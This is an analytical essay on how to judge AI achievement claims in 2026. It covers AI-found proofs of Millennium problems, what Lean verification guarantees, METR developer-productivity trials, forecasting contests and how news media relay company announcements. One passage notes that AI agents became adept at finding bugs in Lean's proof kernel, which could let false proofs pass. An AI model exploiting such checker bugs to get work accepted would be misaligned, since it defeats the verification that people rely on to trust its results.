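The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with velocity growing without bound in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) explains, and the official statement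 of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version of the proof, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

Lean can confirm that the proof is right, but not how the agents found it, which is bitterly disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained all his drafts. He says OpenAI denied that the model had looked up user data but did not answer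 his question about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's training data to settle the dispute.

The proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and this was the one it announced. Any failed attempts wouldn't make a correct proof wrong, but measuring the system's reliability would require counting them.

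The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with three variables in each condition, needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic presented its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the last part. But two companies' systems reached the same result, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, and people can follow the argument in the simpler proofs.

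The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

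This result depended more on a person than the others did. Alpöge says in his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By contrast, most of the results that OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a summary of the reactions (Torres, 2026).

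The names on a paper don't reliably show who did the work. OpenAI has listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its results since the summer, and Anthropic has listed Claude. Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof and accepts the proof only if the conclusion follows from the axioms, so readers don't need to trust the company or model that wrote the proof. But the kernel cannot check whether the statement being proved means what its author intended.

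Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem seems easy to write down:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can pass. If someone required a, b and c to be positive but also required a to be at least as large as c, the theorem would be true and trivial, since a^n + b^n would always be larger than c^n. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think a machine had checked Fermat's Last Theorem.

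Buzzard therefore proposes four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them within about a day of Alpöge's announcement:

1. **Does the formal statement match the intended one?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines.
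3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Could a bug in the kernel have let a false proof through?** Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and reported it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

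The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents proved very good at finding bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner. Con-leche was one of the checkers that approved an Anthropic mathematician's work. Checkers that other people wrote gave the same answer, so an error would have to get past all of them. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

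The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already had it. Checking the statement was harder for Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly new, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

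About 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI did not make a false claim, since it never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a paper that comes with Lean code has not necessarily had its main result checked in Lean. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

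De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight as well as be correct. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline in his announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers, but its 265-page second version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

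This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't make the result less true. AI proofs aren't always opaque, either. Human experts have explained OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### A correct result with limited consequences

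Even when a proof is correct and proves the right statement, its practical meaning can remain unclear. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about many-dimensional grids of points and is meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

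The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is much faster than exponential time but can still be far too slow to be practical. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical exponential method takes about 10^308 steps (2^1024), while a simple quasi-polynomial one might take about 10^30 (1,024^10). These figures illustrate the two kinds of growth and are not estimates for Anthropic's algorithm.

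In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on lattices. The group expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The theorem was right, but it did not mean that AI had broken the next generation of encryption. Lean could not have settled that question, which required people who know how the standards work.

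### Does AI make programmers faster?

Companies that say their tools save programmers time can report only how much people use the tools and how much time programmers think they save. Neither proves the claim, and a randomised trial by METR found that programmers' estimates can be badly wrong.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

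For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result shows that people can work more slowly with AI and still believe that it sped them up, but not that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in 2025. The sample was small, and the developers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to add.

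In an August 2025 follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality. Scoring based only on the automatic tests would have counted the passing attempts as successes.

METR also began a larger trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought both probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some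 tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed much of the time AI saved.

The 19% slowdown can't be assumed to apply to the tools of late 2026, because models have improved greatly since it was measured, as METR's time horizons show. But a better tool does not make its users better at estimating how much time it saves. The kind of trial that could measure the actual time saved is becoming harder to run because fewer developers will work without AI.

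### Forecasts that the world can check

Forecasting is easier to test, because predictions can eventually be compared with what happened. It also avoids contamination, since the answer to a question about next month cannot be in any model's training data.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Luck plays some part in a single contest, so a separate Metaculus comparison is more informative. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in the spring, but it was 20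 points a year earlier.

This is good evidence that AI systems have caught up with very skilled people at a task that involves incomplete information and judgment. Metaculus ran the contest, so the result does not depend on a developer's claim. But the questions must have clear answers within months, unlike many decisions at work. The contest also tested whole systems rather than models on their own.

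A model with good average scores can still make large individual mistakes. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Claude for the chance of such a proof within 40 days. Mowshowitz reports that Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The estimate did not account for the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

### From checkable work to general ability

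Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a computer can check a proof and let a model try again thousands of times, but a wedding happens once and no program can score it.

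The problems whose answers outsiders can check most easily are also the ones best suited to reinforcement learning, so the best-confirmed claims come from the fields where models should be strongest. These claims are not a random sample of what AI can do, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to do an ordinary office job.

The proofs are still strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They also show that systems built on these models can sustain an argument far longer than any person could write down. The forecasting results suggest that progress extends beyond formal problems. But models still do poorly on METR's judgment tasks, and much of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI has no automatic checker like Lean.

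Models with uneven abilities could still have large effects. Much of AI research produces something measurable, such as a faster program or a lower prediction error, so models might improve quickly at it while remaining poor at work that is hard to score, such as planning weddings. If they then found better ways to train models on that kind of work, the gap could close. Williams thinks the Riemann proof might foreshadow faster progress of this kind, but says nobody knows for sure.

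## Does news coverage repeat company announcements, and does it shape what people believe?

Much AI news starts from a company's announcement and quotes people with a stake in the product, but its tone varies widely between newspapers and countries. Nearly all the evidence on whether this coverage changes what people believe about AGI is correlational.

### What prompts a story, and who gets quoted

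The best-known figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for Oxford's Reuters Institute. It analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets, combining counts of topics and sources with a closer reading of the articles. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen's later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as academia.

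These figures are out of date, since they predate ChatGPT by four years. They also don't show that the articles were wrong or flattering, because a reporter can write a critical article about a product launch. But the closer reading found that coverage frequently amplified companies' claims about the value of AI, often with little mention of the debates about its effects.

An article that quotes a professor as well as a company may still lack a view from outside the industry, because the professor may have industry ties too. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a companion study from the Reuters Institute, counted mentions in 114 news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions, although they had only 18.3% of the academic citations. More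 than half of the academics never appeared in the news.

The study could not show which came first. Company press offices may get their researchers into the news, or companies may hire researchers who are already famous.

### Cautious newspapers that still rely on insiders

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) judged *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* more favourably. Trained coders classified 208 of the newspapers' articles about AI. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The few articles that used the term "artificial general intelligence" tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

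Still, 46% of the articles emphasised benefits over costs, while 37% did the reverse. That lead comes from the *Journal*, which supplied almost half of the sample and emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% at the *Times* and 29% at the *Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The balance also depended on whom an article cited. The study counted people as "invested" if they had a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own systems.

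| Sources cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

By these counts, 80% of the articles cited at least one invested person, so even cautious newspapers relied heavily on insiders. The table doesn't prove that adding an independent source makes an article more critical, because a story about a new product and one about police surveillance need different sources and would differ in tone anyway.

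Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in the *Times* emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*.

### Why the findings differ

The British and American studies disagree partly because the British one counted what prompted an article and who spoke in it, while the American one weighed benefits against costs. A gloomy article can still repeat a company's message. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* says that some of the most prominent people in AI have told the public that their products will put most people out of work. A newspaper that reports this warning also passes on the company's own view of how powerful its product is.

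Tone also varied by type of outlet. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, coded the tone of the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. In trade publications 54% were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in the national news media.

A third of the 498 Danish articles dealt with companies' strategy and positioning, making this the largest group. Only 27 were about companies that use little or no AI, although Eurostat figures cited in the study imply that 58% of Danish companies did not use it. Vestergaard and colleagues had the impression that most sources were executives, powerful people and enthusiastic experts, but they didn't count them. They also left out press releases sent through the Ritzau news agency, so their study can't be used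 to measure how much of companies' own text appeared in the news.

AI coverage differs between countries partly because their journalism differs on every subject. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the tone and implied lesson of English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so coverage of AI was slightly less negative than other news there. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but this gap fell to 5.0 points after adjusting for their general tone.

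Coverage also changes over time. The three American dailies wrote less about AI in 2021 and 2022 than in 2019, and far more after ChatGPT was released. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis that found leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil more critical between June 2020 and September 2023 than researchers had assumed. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thesis on that year's coverage, likewise concludes that established American media had moved beyond their early optimism.

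These studies measure sources, topics or tone, but none checks whether the claims in the articles were true, which is what a reader most needs to know about a claim of AGI.

### From launch post to headline

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI briefed reporters and sent them a draft of its post. Companies often do this under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. These briefings give reporters time to prepare, but the company chooses the speakers, figures and comparisons.

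Reporters can seldom check the figures before publishing. ARC Prize's cheapest published run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a single benchmark, cost about $17,000. A newsroom would also need access to the model before its release and someone able to run the test properly. Without an independent result, reporters can most easily explain what a score means by quoting an executive.

Journalists also have a reason not to wait for an outside test. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that even a day's delay can hurt a story because "the system rewards what's new". Warzel describes a swarming effect, in which journalists see everyone in their social media feeds discussing a subject and conclude that the whole world is discussing it.

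Copying adds to the effect, because ten articles that repeat one briefing can look like ten confirmations even if nobody has checked the claim. Some British technology journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. One tabloid reporter admitted to reworking information that other outlets had gathered, and called this close to stealing.

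News outlets then shorten the claim to fit a headline. Axios correctly attributed "the AGI era" to OpenAI, but a headline has no room for the fact that Brockman gave no threshold for AGI.

Porto thinks coverage most lacks follow-up reporting, such as on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. The Next Web was a useful exception when it corrected its own comparison of Astra's scores. This account of the process is based on interviews and individual cases, so it does not show how often each step goes wrong.

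### Coverage of AGI itself

Research on news about AGI in particular is scarce. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, by the team behind the 2018 British study, argues that the sources newspapers chose and the comparisons they made encouraged people to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could together solve nearly any problem. Readers could get this impression without any article claiming that a particular system was AGI.

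Briefly's commentary *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* predicted that an executive would soon make the claim in front of "a screen full of benchmark scores", and warned that the news media might not be ready. There seems to be no large study yet of how the media covered the claims of September 2026.

Some reporters do more than repeat a forecast. In March 2025, Fortune quoted Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, on how near AGI might be. It also said that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, and gave Yann LeCun's opposing view. But Fortune interpreted the AAAI survey loosely in the same article, which shows that sceptical coverage can overstate its evidence too.

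### What happens to exaggeration in press releases

The clearest evidence that news stories repeat exaggerations from press releases comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original research papers and the resulting news stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

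The study looked at university press releases, not those of AI companies, and it is observational, so some journalists might have exaggerated even if the releases had not. It still suggests that much of the apparent sensationalism in news stories is already in the press releases journalists receive. AI launches may be harder to report well, because a health reporter can check a press release against a published paper, while an AI company may not disclose the settings behind its scores.

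Research on AI news can be exaggerated too. The study of the three American dailies analysed only newspaper articles and did not ask readers what they expected of AI. Yet Corvinus University of Budapest's press release about it, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), says that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences people's expectations. Vicsek and colleagues themselves write that audiences rarely, if ever, simply adopt the way the news presents a subject.

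### Old models, new headlines

Uncritical use of press releases can inflate product stories, but it can also make AI look weaker than it is, as when a study of one old chatbot becomes a sceptical-sounding headline about what "AI" cannot do. The study's abstract often already contains the over-general wording, and a press office or a hurried reporter may repeat it.

*Disappointment or hype?*, published in January 2026, states in its abstract that coverage "tends to adopt a cautious tone". The abstract uses the present tense but doesn't mention that every article in the main analysis dates from July 2021 to June 2022. Anyone who read only the abstract could take it as evidence about how American newspapers treat today's claims of AGI.

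Those articles also show that cautious coverage is not always accurate. In late June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. The criticism of existing systems may have been fair, but readers who took it as a forecast would have been badly prepared for what followed. Vicsek and colleagues similarly argue that articles about AI's present limitations can lead readers to assume that the future will look much the same.

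### Does the coverage change what people expect?

Americans are uneasy about AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A week later, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Both polls came out within five weeks of OpenAI's "AGI era" briefing, but they don't show whether the news influenced people or whether people believe that AGI has arrived, since someone can worry about a future danger without thinking it is close.

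In a survey in Sweden reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away. The paper came out in April 2025, a month after Fortune quoted Amodei's view that AGI could come as early as 2026. Company forecasts evidently had not persuaded everyone, though this doesn't show that they had no effect. Some respondents may never have heard the forecasts, and others might have given even later dates without them.

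Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, come closer to the question by examining how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with the public's estimates of AI development. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that differences in media framing across Europe are associated with differences in public opinion.

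These are correlations, and they have at least three possible explanations. News coverage may make people expect more of AI. People who already expect AGI may read more about it. Or something else, such as working in technology, may lead people both to follow the news and to expect rapid progress.

Experiments can separate these explanations, but the existing ones address other questions. In an experiment on AI image generators, particular media messages influenced people's responses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with training or work experience in machine learning before and after a short reading, and found no significant change in their views. However, experts who have already thought about AI are probably harder to persuade than the general public, and the readings were not news reports of company claims.

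A simple experiment could directly test whether news coverage affects when people expect AGI. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a launch story that quotes an executive on AGI, the same story with the missing definition and test conditions added, or an article on another subject, then ask when they expect AGI. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Even a clear result would only measure the effect of reading one article once, whereas most people see the claim in dozens of headlines over several years.
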